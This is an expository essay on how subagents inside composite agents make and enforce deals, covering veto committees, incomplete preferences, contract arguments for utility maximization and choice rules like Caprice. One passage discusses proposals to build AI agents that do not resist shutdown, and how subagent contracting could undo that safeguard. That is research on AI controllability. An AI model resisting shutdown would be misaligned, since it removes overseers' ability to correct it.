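# Commitment, Enforcement and Incomplete Contracts Inside Composite Agents

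## Composite agents and why their internal deals need binding

A composite agent is one whose choices result from the interaction of subagents, parts that an observer can describe as having their own goals. Examples include a person who wants both to finish a degree and to sleep late, a committee whose members favour different candidates, and a firm whose sales department wants to offer every customer something special while its production department wants long runs of one product. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) also includes countries, such as the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has weighed their rights against central power ever since.

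Subagents can often gain by making deals with one another. Many of these deals involve promises about future behaviour, which are worth little unless something makes the subagents keep them. A court can enforce a deal between two firms, but it is much less clear what enforces one between subagents inside a person.

### Preferences, utility and dominated strategies

An agent has a *preference* for one option over another when it would give up the second to get the first. Someone who trades a cheese pizza for a mushroom pizza prefers mushroom to cheese. Preferences are *complete* when, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or counts the two as equally good. They are *incomplete* when there is a gap, meaning a pair that the agent neither ranks nor regards as a tie. An agent that is indifferent between mushroom and pepperoni will swap one for the other and back again as long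 as swapping is free, while an agent with a gap between them keeps whichever pizza it already has.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each option so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number, for instance 0 to cheese pizza, 1 to mushroom and 4 to sausage. When the result is uncertain, the agent's *expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. An even chance of cheese or sausage has an expected utility of 2, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will take it over a guaranteed mushroom pizza.

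A *dominated strategy* is a plan that leaves an agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another plan it could have followed. For example, someone who pays a cent to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one and another cent to swap back ends up with the same pizza and two cents less than if they had done nothing. Agents with circular preferences are vulnerable to this kind of loss. This vulnerability motivates the usual case for modelling agents with utility functions, which rests on coherence theorems. Roughly, these theorems show that an agent either behaves as if it maximized some utility function or wastes resources.

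The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses. If two people divide ten coins, the divisions on the frontier are those that hand out all ten. Subagents have something to bargain about only when their current outcome is not on the frontier.

Whether every subagent can gain from joining a composite depends on the number of possible outcomes. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which a likelier outcome is also a more favoured one. To form the composite, they raise each distribution to the power of a weight, multiply the results and rescale. A member benefits if its expected welfare is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. With only two possible outcomes, two members that differ can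 never pool without a loss to one of them, because the pooled probability lies between their own and the member that was more confident of its favourite outcome ends up with a lower probability of it. With three or more outcomes, Lee and colleagues prove that there are groups in which every member gains. However, their definition fixes the weights in advance, whereas subagents that can change their minds have no guarantee that the terms of their deal will stay fixed.

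### A committee in which every member has a veto

Much of the connection between subagents and incomplete preferences comes from Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019). In his example, a committee chooses a pizza and changes its choice only by unanimous consent. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. The table makes the consequences easier to see by giving possible utilities for his four pizzas and for a fifth with extra mushrooms.

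| Pizza | Utility to the pepperoni member | Utility to the mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Extra mushroom | 0 | 2 |
| Pepperoni and mushroom | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap if somebody gains and nobody loses. It will move from cheese to any other pizza, and from mushroom to extra mushroom. It will not move between mushroom and pepperoni in either direction, because the member who prefers the current pizza objects. The committee as a whole has a preferential gap between the two. Nobody can lead it through a cycle of swaps and collect a fee at each one, since every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off.

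Giving the same number to any two pizzas the committee does not rank would not produce a utility function that fits its preferences. Pepperoni would need the same number as both mushroom and extra mushroom, which would make the two mushroom pizzas equal, although the committee prefers extra mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, call preferences with this pattern strongly incomplete: the agent ranks two options against each other but ranks neither against some third. Without the fifth pizza, equal numbers would work, and the committee would differ from an ordinary utility maximizer only in refusing to make swaps that change nothing. So a gap in the ranking is by itself a rather weak departure from utility maximization, and the interesting cases are the strongly incomplete ones.

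Conversely, Wentworth claims that a veto committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. With finitely many options, an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences in many ways, each giving a complete ranking. For any pair that the agent does not rank, at least one of these rankings puts the first option higher and at least one puts the second higher. A committee with one member for each ranking therefore agrees about every pair that the agent ranks and disagrees about every pair that it does not, so its unanimous decisions match the agent's own. Usually far fewer members are enough. Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number the order dimension of the preferences. It is two for the pizzas, and it can be infinite when there are infinitely many options.

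Wentworth used pizza as a toy case but was more interested in financial markets. Traders accept only exchanges that leave them no worse off, and they do not spontaneously redistribute wealth among themselves. The distribution of wealth therefore depends on the market's history, and it affects the market's later choices even when prices are the same. On this account, a market can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function of its own. He suspected that people are similar. Their choices also depend heavily on the path that led to them, and he was willing to bet that a set of negotiating subagents describes a person better than a single utility function does.

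His argument covers only choices between certain outcomes, and he left extending it to uncertainty as an open problem. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) had already solved a related problem. It drops the requirement that preferences over lotteries be complete, keeps the other standard axioms of expected utility, and shows that, under a technical condition on the set of prizes, a set of utility functions represents the preferences. The agent prefers one lottery to another when all the functions in the set agree, so the set is again a veto committee. Because each lottery has stated odds, the theorem does not cover members who disagree about probabilities.

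Both results show that an agent with incomplete preferences chooses *as if* it were a committee of subagents, not that it actually contains any. The distinction matters for deals because subagents can negotiate or break their word only if they actually pursue goals and are not just part of a mathematical representation.

### A favour today for a favour tomorrow

A veto protects each member from losing at any step, so it also blocks every bargain in which a member must lose first and gain later. Suppose two subagents, A and B, know each other's utilities exactly. Today A can give up 1 unit of utility to give B 3, and tomorrow B can do the same for A. They will not meet again after that.

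| What happens | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 |
| A pays today, B does not pay tomorrow | −1 | 3 |
| A does not pay today, B pays tomorrow | 3 | −1 |
| Both pay | 2 | 2 |

If both pay, each gains 2. But by the time B chooses tomorrow, A's choice has already been made, and B will lose 1 by paying and nothing by not paying, so B does not pay. A foresees this today and therefore chooses between −1 and 0. A does not pay either, and both end up with nothing, although both would be better off if both paid.

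The same thing can happen inside one person. Suppose A is the wish for leisure and B the wish for a promotion. A gives up a free weekend so that an important report gets done, in return for a promised week's holiday next month. By then the report is finished, and B has nothing further to gain from the holiday.

A's forecast is correct, so ignorance does not cause this failure. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) defines a commitment problem as the inability to make credible threats or promises, and cites prominent scholarship holding that rational agents fail to cooperate only because of commitment problems or information problems. On that view, if A and B know everything about each other, their failure must come from a commitment problem. A simple promise from B would not help. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes this point about the prisoner's dilemma, the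 standard game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. A non-binding promise does not change the payoffs, so it gives neither player a reason to act differently.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that the prisoner's dilemma disappears if one player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does. In the exchange of favours, only B needs this power, because A moves first. If B can bind itself today to return A's favour tomorrow, A gets 2 by doing the favour and 0 by refusing, so A does it. But A must believe that B is bound, so a commitment that A cannot verify is no better than an unenforced promise.

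According to Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume derived the institution of promising from the difficulty of trusting others to return help. Two people could help each other harvest crops that ripen at different times, but whoever helps first has to rely on the other's gratitude, which Hume thought a poor security among selfish people. Ngo raises the same problem for subagents, which have no external enforcement to fall back on. Later versions of an agent may come under heavy pressure to break commitments that earlier versions made, especially when the earlier versions were badly mistaken and the commitments have become burdensome.

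### Three ways to make the deal hold

An outside enforcer can hold B to its word by fining B whenever A has paid and B has not. Any fine above 1 makes paying the better choice for B, so A can count on B to pay, and the exchange goes ahead without anyone ever collecting the fine. The enforcer has to stand outside the bargain, but it may belong to the same composite agent, like a chief executive who holds two departments to an agreement. The exchange creates a total gain of 4, so the enforcer is worth having only if it costs less than that to run. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, raises the same concern about the cost of a powerful arbitrator that would check agreements between future AI systems. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices, points out that legal contracts leave things unspecified and are costly to enforce, and that a mediator may exploit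 its position.

B may also keep its word because of what comes afterwards. If A and B expect to exchange favours repeatedly, B saves 1 by defaulting tomorrow but may lose every later favour. An agreement is *self-enforcing* if each party prefers to keep it at every point, with no outside enforcer. Hume's own solution was of this kind. As Mattey explains it, saying "I promise" creates a new motive, because anyone who says it and then defaults cannot expect to be trusted again. Leskelä gives the example of lending an expensive camera, which feels safer with a sibling than with a stranger because one will be dealing with the sibling for years. According to *Conditional Recall*, reputation works only if the parties can observe accurately who has kept faith and are patient enough to care about later rounds. Ngo hopes for something similar between the successive selves of one agent. An agent that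 breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to honour the ones it makes now, so it may benefit from cultivating loyalty to itself. He presents this as a possibility that still needs working out.

The remaining route is to remove B's choice in advance. B might, for example, hand its payment to a mechanism that releases it automatically once A has paid. The classic illustration, which Leskelä also uses, is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. This requires no punishment and works whether or not the drivers will meet again. But as the example shows, the power to commit serves threats as well as cooperation. Computer programs can use a version of this route if each agent commits to its source code and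 lets the other read it before they interact. *Conditional Recall* points out that this can fail because the other side may be unable to inspect the code fully, and the owner may alter it after the inspection.

Researchers disagree about whether a composite agent needs binding contracts between its subagents, and about what it becomes if it has them. Wentworth and Lorell, who withdraw part of the 2019 argument, hold that subagents will use contracts to complete their joint preferences and so become a single utility maximizer. Critics reply that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies without contracts if it follows a suitable choice rule. A third view is that subagents should agree on a shared decision procedure rather than a single utility function.

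## The view that contracts merge subagents into one utility maximizer

Vetoes protect a committee from losses, but they can still lead it to turn down two offers that together would have left every member better off. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this with Wentworth, who came to agree that he had overlooked it. The traders in *Why Subagents?* could exchange goods but not sign contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell add contracts and reach the opposite conclusion. Subagents gain by agreeing in advance to waive some of their vetoes, and once they have made every agreement worth making, the composite agent behaves like a single utility maximizer.

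### Two trades that a market refuses

Wentworth's case against Soares began with a market in which Alice and Bob trade peppers and mushrooms. Both want both goods, but Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms. The price is three peppers for a mushroom, and an outsider offers the market 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. If Alice owns almost everything, with 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, she accepts. If Bob owns almost everything, with 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, he refuses. The price is the same in both cases, so the market's choice depends on something that can't be inferred from the price.

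Soares replied that Wentworth was looking at the wrong outcomes. A market can have preferences over how many peppers and mushrooms each person gets, rather than over the totals, and it can consistently value a gain for Alice differently from the same gain for Bob.

Wentworth then gave an example that still works after this change. In one trade, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In another, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have 2 more peppers and Bob would be back where he started, so the market has passed up a guaranteed gain.

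Soares denied that competent traders would let this happen. They would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper, leaving each with one more than before. Even without side payments, they could agree on a plan in advance. Suppose an outsider is equally likely to offer a trade in which Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. An agreement to accept whichever trade comes is worth about $500,000 to each. Soares added that agents with a suitable decision theory would keep to such a plan without signing anything.

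Both of his solutions involve a promise that someone will later want to break. In one, Alice must hand over the pepper after Bob has already accepted his losing trade. In the other, either Alice or Bob must pay a dollar and get nothing for it.

Wentworth also objected that the traders cannot simply maximize their total utility, because doubling all of Alice's utilities would double her influence on the total without changing any of her choices. Soares agreed that utility functions alone do not settle how to combine agents, since one also needs to know what each agent considers fair.

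By the end, the two disagreed less about the logic of the argument than about where it applied. Wentworth remarked that the pancreas and the thalamus, which both draw on the body's energy supply, will not start making side deals. Soares accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding guaranteed losses, but he expected highly capable agents to do both. His claim is therefore about subagents that can recognise a good deal and have some way to make it, and it hardly applies to the parts of a body.

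Work by the Harvard economist Zeckhauser concerns groups that need unanimous consent to leave the status quo but can share the proceeds, such as those that drill for oil or make hostile takeover bids. If the members agree on probabilities and their utility functions have the same shape, from one standard family, an efficient group chooses among risks as if it had a utility function of that family too, however it shares the money. From almost any starting position, all other groups will accept a gamble between lotteries that they would refuse one by one, much as Alice and Bob would accept the coin toss between their two trades. A single expected utility maximizer would never do this, because if each lottery is worse than the status quo, so is any gamble between them. So outside the special case, a group that needs everyone's consent is not yet a single maximizer, even if it bargains efficiently.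 This fits Soares's view that a merger requires agreements made in advance.

### A contract about pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell work out the idea in a setting without side payments. John and David share a pizza, and a few times someone offers to replace it with another kind, chosen at random. They accept only if both prefer the new pizza. John and David have the following utilities.

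| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Utility to John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. As a pair, they rank pepperoni above mushroom but do not rank anchovy against either. Their joint preferences are therefore strongly incomplete, and no utility function fits them.

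John and David could move from mushroom to anchovy and then from anchovy to pepperoni, but John vetoes the first move and David vetoes the second. Suppose that before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which each agrees not to veto that move. Their joint ranking is now complete, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. If chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni are much more common than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy, David will often give up his favourite of the three and seldom get it in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having a random draw decide, as soon as the two sign, whether each waiver takes effect. They choose the probabilities so that the overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

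Suppose only one offer will arrive. With probability 0.6, John and David hold mushroom and someone offers them anchovy. With probability 0.4, they hold anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. David's waiver always takes effect. The table shows what happens for different probabilities that John's waiver takes effect.

| Contract | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
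|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| John waives with probability 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| John waives with probability 2/3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| John always waives | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

When John waives with probability 2/3, he and David move from mushroom to anchovy with probability 0.4 and from anchovy to pepperoni with probability 0.4. The net effect is that 0.4 of probability shifts from mushroom to pepperoni while the chance of anchovy stays the same, and each of them gains 0.4.

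A contract that keeps the chance of anchovy constant and only turns mushroom into pepperoni benefits everyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom, whatever they think of anchovy. With the utilities used here, both also gain if John always waives, but that depends on the particular numbers. If John gave anchovy −10, he would expect −2.8 without a contract and −4.8 if he always waived. If he waived with a probability of 2/3, he would expect −2.4, which is still 0.4 better than having no contract.

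### From one contract to a utility function

The same construction works for any three options X, Y and Z, if the agent prefers Y to X and does not rank Z against either. The contract adds a preference for Z over X with probability p and a preference for Y over Z with probability q. Raising p makes Z more frequent, and raising q makes it less frequent.

One can find the right values by first setting both probabilities to 1. If this makes Z more frequent than it was without a contract, one keeps the second probability at 1 and lowers the first. When the first reaches 0, the agent sometimes leaves Z and never moves to it from X, so Z is less frequent than it was originally. Since the frequency changes continuously, the intermediate value theorem implies that it equals its original value somewhere in between. If Z is instead less frequent than it was originally when both probabilities are 1,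 the same procedure works with the two probabilities exchanged. In the pizza example, the chance of anchovy is 0.6 when both waivers always take effect and 0 when only David's does. It equals its original value of 0.4 when John's probability is 2/3.

Wentworth and Lorell then show that preferences without strong incompleteness fit a utility function. They start with each option in its own set and repeatedly merge any two sets where the agent has no preference between any member of one and any member of the other. When no more sets can be merged, the agent has no preferences within a set and at least one preference between any two sets.

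Suppose the agent prefers x, in one set, to y, in another. Let z be any other member of y's set, so that the agent does not rank y against z. It must rank x against z, because otherwise x, y and z would form the strongly incomplete pattern. It cannot prefer z to x, because then it would also prefer z to y. So it prefers x to z. Repeating the argument shows that it prefers everything in the first set to everything in the second. The sets therefore have an order, and numbering them in that order gives a utility function.

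John and David's contract leads to such a function whatever the result of the draw. If both waivers take effect, their ranking is complete. If only David's takes effect, they prefer pepperoni to both mushroom and anchovy but do not rank those two against each other. A function that gives mushroom and anchovy the same number fits these preferences, except that John and David refuse to swap one for the other.

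The last step is to argue that the joint preferences are not in equilibrium while they are strongly incomplete, because there is a contract that every subagent prefers to having none. The subagents can stop contracting only when no strong incompleteness remains, and the composite agent then has a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell summarize this as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". They claim only that some improvement always exists, not that their randomized contract is the best available. They also don't claim to have a fully rigorous proof, and hope that someone else will supply one.

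They wrote the argument up because Elliott Thornley had suggested using incomplete preferences to build AI agents that do not resist shutdown. If agents tend to complete their preferences, this safeguard may not last. Thornley replies that an agent that looks ahead can avoid dominated strategies without completing its preferences. He develops the approach further in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), which proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length.

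### The temptation to break the contract

By signing, John takes on a 0.4 chance of losing 1, when he allows a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and a 0.4 chance of gaining 2, when David allows a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. David faces the same chances of the same loss and gain, so each expects to gain 0.4 and is right to sign.

Then the offer arrives. If they hold mushroom and John's waiver is in effect, John can accept anchovy and drop from 2 to 1, or use his veto and keep 2. If they hold anchovy, David can accept pepperoni and drop from 3 to 2, or use his veto and keep 3. Whoever has to waive his veto loses 1 and, because there is only one offer, gets nothing back later. The contract works like insurance, so unlike the second party in the exchange of favours, he has received no favour to return. If nothing stops him, he will use the veto. Both of them can foresee this, so an unenforced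 contract leaves them with 1.8 and 1.6, the same as no contract.

David may want to get out of the contract even earlier. With probability 1/3, the draw releases John from his waiver while David's remains in force. David's expected utility then falls to 1.4, less than he had before signing, so he would prefer to cancel the contract before any offer comes. The enforcer therefore has to hold him to it from the draw onward. It also has to penalize him by more than 1 unit of utility if he breaks the promise when the offer arrives, or else remove his veto.

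Wentworth and Lorell treat contracting, precommitting and self-modifying as different routes to the same result, but these routes raise different enforcement problems. If David only promises not to use his veto, he still has it and a reason to use it, whereas self-modification that removes the veto leaves him no way to break the agreement. Their argument explains why subagents would want to make binding agreements, but assumes that they can.

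### Bargaining, beliefs and foresight

Even with perfect enforcement, John and David have to agree on terms. If David always waives, both benefit as long as John waives with probability above 1/3. David would like John always to waive, which gives David 2.6, while John would like to waive as rarely as David will accept, which gives John almost 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this is a bargaining problem and that the subagents could end up with a dominated outcome if bargaining breaks down. They do not say which terms the parties will choose, although the terms determine the merged agent's preferences.

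The same gap appears in Wentworth and Lorell's later proposal for an AI with one subagent that pursues a task and another that pursues shutdown. As *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn’t solve the Shutdown Problem* points out, each subagent has a veto, but the proposal does not specify how the two would reach an agreement.

Differences in belief can prevent a deal even when everyone knows everyone's utilities. In the pizza contract, each man risks losing 1 for a chance to gain 2. Suppose each thinks there is a 70% chance that the offer will be the one he has to waive. David would accept only if John's waiver were more than 1.16 times as likely to take effect as his own, and John would accept only if it were less than 0.86 times as likely. These conditions can't both hold. In this example, no deal is possible if each man thinks the chance of getting the offer he has to waive is two thirds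 or more. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that subagents who disagree about the odds might restore the gains through bets or insurance, but they do not show how.

Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge an oddity in their model. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but they trade *myopically*, considering only whether they like the new pizza better than the old one. Wentworth and Lorell think this makes sense if something other than the subagents sets the preferences beforehand, such as a designer, evolution or a training process. *Crystal Healing*, a post drafted before theirs, explores how expected utility maximizers might form in this way out of systems with incomplete preferences, and which preferences different training regimes would select. On this version of the argument, the subagents do not have to negotiate or keep their word, because whatever shapes them has already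 removed the vetoes.

The other way to deal with the oddity is to let the subagents look ahead at every stage. John and David might then trade a better pizza for mushroom because many vegetarians are offering sausage in exchange for mushroom. They would value each pizza by what they can expect to get from holding it, rather than by how much they enjoy it. That value changes over time. Mushroom becomes less useful as the last chances to trade approach, or if they learn that few vegetarians are around. A fixed ranking cannot reflect these changes, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the subagents would instead have to commit to a policy, a rule for what to do as circumstances and information change. They leave this version of the argument for future work.

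Wentworth and Lorell do, however, challenge economists, most of whom deny that real markets have a *representative agent*, a single utility maximizer whose preferences sum up those of the whole market. If the economists are right, Wentworth and Lorell argue, there are unclaimed gains, and a third party could arrange the missing contracts and take a share. In the pizza example, John and David would each give up as much as 0.4 units of utility for the contract. But a market may equally lack a representative agent because such contracts cost more to write and enforce than they are worth.

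### Choices that nobody can undo

The pizza contract works because John and David might go from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. Some choices don't allow a second step like this. Suppose John and David each care only about their own fate, except that each would rather the other did well if his own fate stays the same. Each prefers freedom to prison and prison to death. If David is dead, both prefer that John be free rather than in prison. But they don't jointly rank either of these outcomes against one in which John is dead and David is alive. This is the same pattern as with the pizzas, so their joint preferences are strongly incomplete.

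A contract like the pizza one would first replace "John in prison, David dead" with "John dead, David alive", and then replace that with "John free, David dead". The contract is useless because the first step would require bringing David back to life, and the second would require the same for John. Critics of the merger argument add that many ordinary decisions are similarly hard to reverse, including how to live one's life and what kind of society to build.

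One reply is that irreversibility only means that certain offers have no chance of arriving. If nobody will ever offer John and David pepperoni for anchovy, John's waiver can only hurt him and David's never applies, so they have no reason to sign. Wentworth accepted that his argument may not hold in such cases. He made a weaker claim instead, that the subagents could add the missing preference and be no worse off, because it would never affect what they do. But then they would also gain nothing by adding it, so the equilibrium argument no longer gives a reason to expect them to move towards a utility function.

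Another reply is that the parties can make their deal earlier, while both outcomes are still possible. Two castaways who expect a rescue boat with room for one could agree to draw lots for the place. Each would have an even chance of survival, which may be better than a fight that could kill them both. But when the boat comes, the loser would have to give up his life to keep the agreement, and no fine for breaking it could make that the better choice for him.

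## The view that a rule of choice makes the contract unnecessary

Wentworth and Lorell compare a committee that uses all its vetoes with one that has given some of them up by contract. Thornley replied that an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't need a contract. If it compares whole plans instead of single swaps, it can avoid dominated strategies and still keep its preferences incomplete. Petersen developed this idea into a set of theorems. Thornley wanted to defend his shutdown proposal, but the argument applies to any agent that leaves some options unranked.

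### Two money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of offers that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have had, even though it knew about all the offers in advance. Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) describes an agent that does not rank a Fabergé egg (A) against its long-lost wedding album (B). Adding a dollar to the egg (A+) or taking one away (A−) does not create a preference, so this is a gap and not a tie. A committee of a collector and a sentimental member would have these preferences with, for example, the following utilities.

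| Option | Utility to the collector | Utility to the sentimental member |
|---|---|---|
| A−: the egg, less a dollar | 9 | −1 |
| A: the egg | 10 | 0 |
| A+: the egg and a dollar | 11 | 1 |
| B: the album | 0 | 10 |

Both money pumps begin with an agent that owns the egg and can swap it for the album. In the version that ends in a missed improvement, an agent that accepts can then swap the album for the egg and a dollar. An agent that keeps the egg never gets the dollar. In the version that ends in a loss, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested, an agent that accepts can then swap the album and a dollar for the egg. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

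A committee with vetoes avoids the loss because the collector refuses to give up the egg, but that refusal also makes the committee miss the improvement. An agent that picks at random between two options it does not rank can take the loss in the first case and miss the improvement in the second.

| Rule | Possible results when A+ comes last | Possible results when A− comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Swap only for something preferred (veto rule) | A | A |
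| Pick at random between unranked options | A, B or A+ | A, B or A− |
| Caprice rule | B or A+ | A or B |

As Thornley points out, the agent never has to take the loss. At each step, it could choose the better path without going against any of its preferences. It only needs a way to choose between options it does not rank.

### The Caprice rule

Thornley's Caprice rule forbids a plan if another available plan leads to a result that is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the remaining plans.

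When A+ comes last, the agent has three plans, which lead to A, B and A+. Both members prefer A+ to A, so the rule excludes keeping the egg. The agent swaps the egg for the album and then either stops or goes on to A+. When A− comes last, the rule excludes only A−, so the agent may keep the egg or end with the album. In both cases it avoids a dominated result, though it still has no ranking between egg and album. It makes, without a contract, the same kind of improvement for which John and David needed their pizza contract.

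The rule sometimes requires the agent to remember its earlier options. An agent that has swapped its egg for the album does not rank the album against the egg minus a dollar, so its preferences alone would let it trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. It must refuse because it could have kept the egg without losing the dollar. Thornley states this as a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down.

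He also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose an agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z. The policy would force the agent to act against its preferences if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left only Z when the agent prefers Y to Z. But then the agent would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and therefore X to Z. An agent that foresaw these options would have taken X, since both are worse. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers it will get, and that it can predict its own later choices.

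### Petersen's dynamic strong maximality

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) generalizes this result. It builds on a choice rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) for agents whose preferences may be neither complete nor transitive. Bradley requires only *Suzumura consistency*, which rules out any cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. Under his rule, *strong maximality*, the agent discards every option it ranks below another, and then every option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.

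*Dynamic strong maximality* adds a tie-breaker for sequential choices. At each point, the agent considers the plans that strong maximality currently allows and picks one that was not strictly worse than another plan earlier on. An agent that holds the album may currently keep it or take the egg less a dollar. The tie-breaker excludes the second option because it was worse than keeping the egg. The agent uses the tie-breaker only between plans it already finds acceptable, so it never has to choose something it likes less.

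Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Without uncertainty, an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is unexploitable even if it uses plain strong maximality and never looks past the next step. Opportunism is harder to achieve, but he proves that two kinds of planner achieve it if they use dynamic strong maximality.

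One kind of planner looks ahead, chooses a plan and reconsiders it at every step, without asking whether it will stick to it. For this planner, the result holds in all cases without uncertainty, and in uncertain cases where the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The other kind works backwards from its last choice, predicting what it would do at each point. For this planner, the result holds without that restriction on the probabilities, but not for strong maximality without the tie-breaker.

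The theorems assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that it has precise probabilities for whatever it does not know. They hold for any finite number of plans, not just for small examples like the egg and the album. In essence, they show that the agent will carry out only plans it would have accepted at the start. Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion that a non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization therefore does not hold for agents that choose this way.

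### Plans with uncertain results

Wentworth objected that real agents, even far-sighted ones, often do not know which trades they will be able to make. Suppose an agent that gives up its egg has only an even chance of later being offered A+. If it swaps and then takes A+ whenever it can, each committee member expects 5.5. If it keeps the egg, the collector gets 10 and the sentimental member gets 0. The committee does not rank these plans, so neither is dominated. Thornley therefore argues that the Caprice rule still works when future trades are uncertain.

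Thornley shows that a stricter standard of choice produces a cycle. Under this standard, the agent ought to swap because swapping cannot lead to anything it ranks below the egg and may lead to something better. Let B+ and B− be slightly better and worse versions of the album. The agent would have to prefer B to an even chance of B− or A+, prefer that gamble to A, prefer A to an even chance of A− or B+, and prefer that gamble to B.

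Philosophers still disagree about how an agent with gaps in its preferences should compare gambles. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks and is offered a coin toss. On heads, she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, and on tails she gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. On average, she gains one of each, which she would gladly accept as a gift. But she does not prefer either result to what she has now. Lederman finds it strange that she should still prefer to play, since she does not care about tossing coins as such.

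This reaction rests on *Negative Dominance*, the principle that if someone prefers one gamble to another, they must prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that, for agents with incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Under Independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change their order. Petersen evaluates uncertain plans by their average value under each of the agent's utility functions, and by that method Mira should play.

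The question is easier to answer if Mira is really a committee, with one member who wants marbles and another who wants matchsticks. Each expects to gain one object, so both want to play, but under Negative Dominance the committee would turn down a deal that all its members want. However, if the members can still veto the deal when the coin lands, whoever stands to lose two objects will refuse, so they have to bind themselves before the toss to get the benefit.

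### A dilemma for the contract argument

Thornley poses a dilemma for Wentworth and Lorell. If an agent knows that it can reach A+ by way of B, the Caprice rule forbids keeping A, so a contract adds nothing. If the agent doesn't know, it keeps A without realizing what it has missed, so it is under no pressure to change its preferences. Thornley compares the second case to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

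Thornley accepts Wentworth and Lorell's point that a designer or a training process could complete a short-sighted agent's preferences for it. But he points out that coherence arguments were supposed to show that capable agents will come to act like utility maximizers because they themselves see that it benefits them.

He adds that even a far-sighted designer may gain nothing by committing an agent to a choice. Suppose a short-sighted agent will face one of two equally likely money pumps and choose between A and B. In one, choosing A means missing A+, and in the other, choosing B means missing B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a dominated result is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for any p, so committing it always to choose A, or always to choose B, doesn't change that chance.

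A commitment helps if one of the money pumps is more likely than the other. If the pump with A+ has a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, a designer can lower the chance of a dominated result to 0.4 by committing the agent to B. To lower it further, the designer would have to make the agent far-sighted, and a far-sighted agent could use the Caprice rule.

The figure of 0.5 depends on the agent choosing A equally often in both money pumps. A committee with vetoes may not do this, because its choice depends on what it already has. If it holds A when A+ is within reach and B when B+ is within reach, it will refuse to swap in both cases and always get a dominated result. Committing it to prefer A to B would then reduce the chance of a dominated result from 1 to 0.5. So the example shows that commitments can be useless for an agent that chooses at random, but a committee with vetoes may still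 benefit from one.

### Resolute choice and the case for completeness

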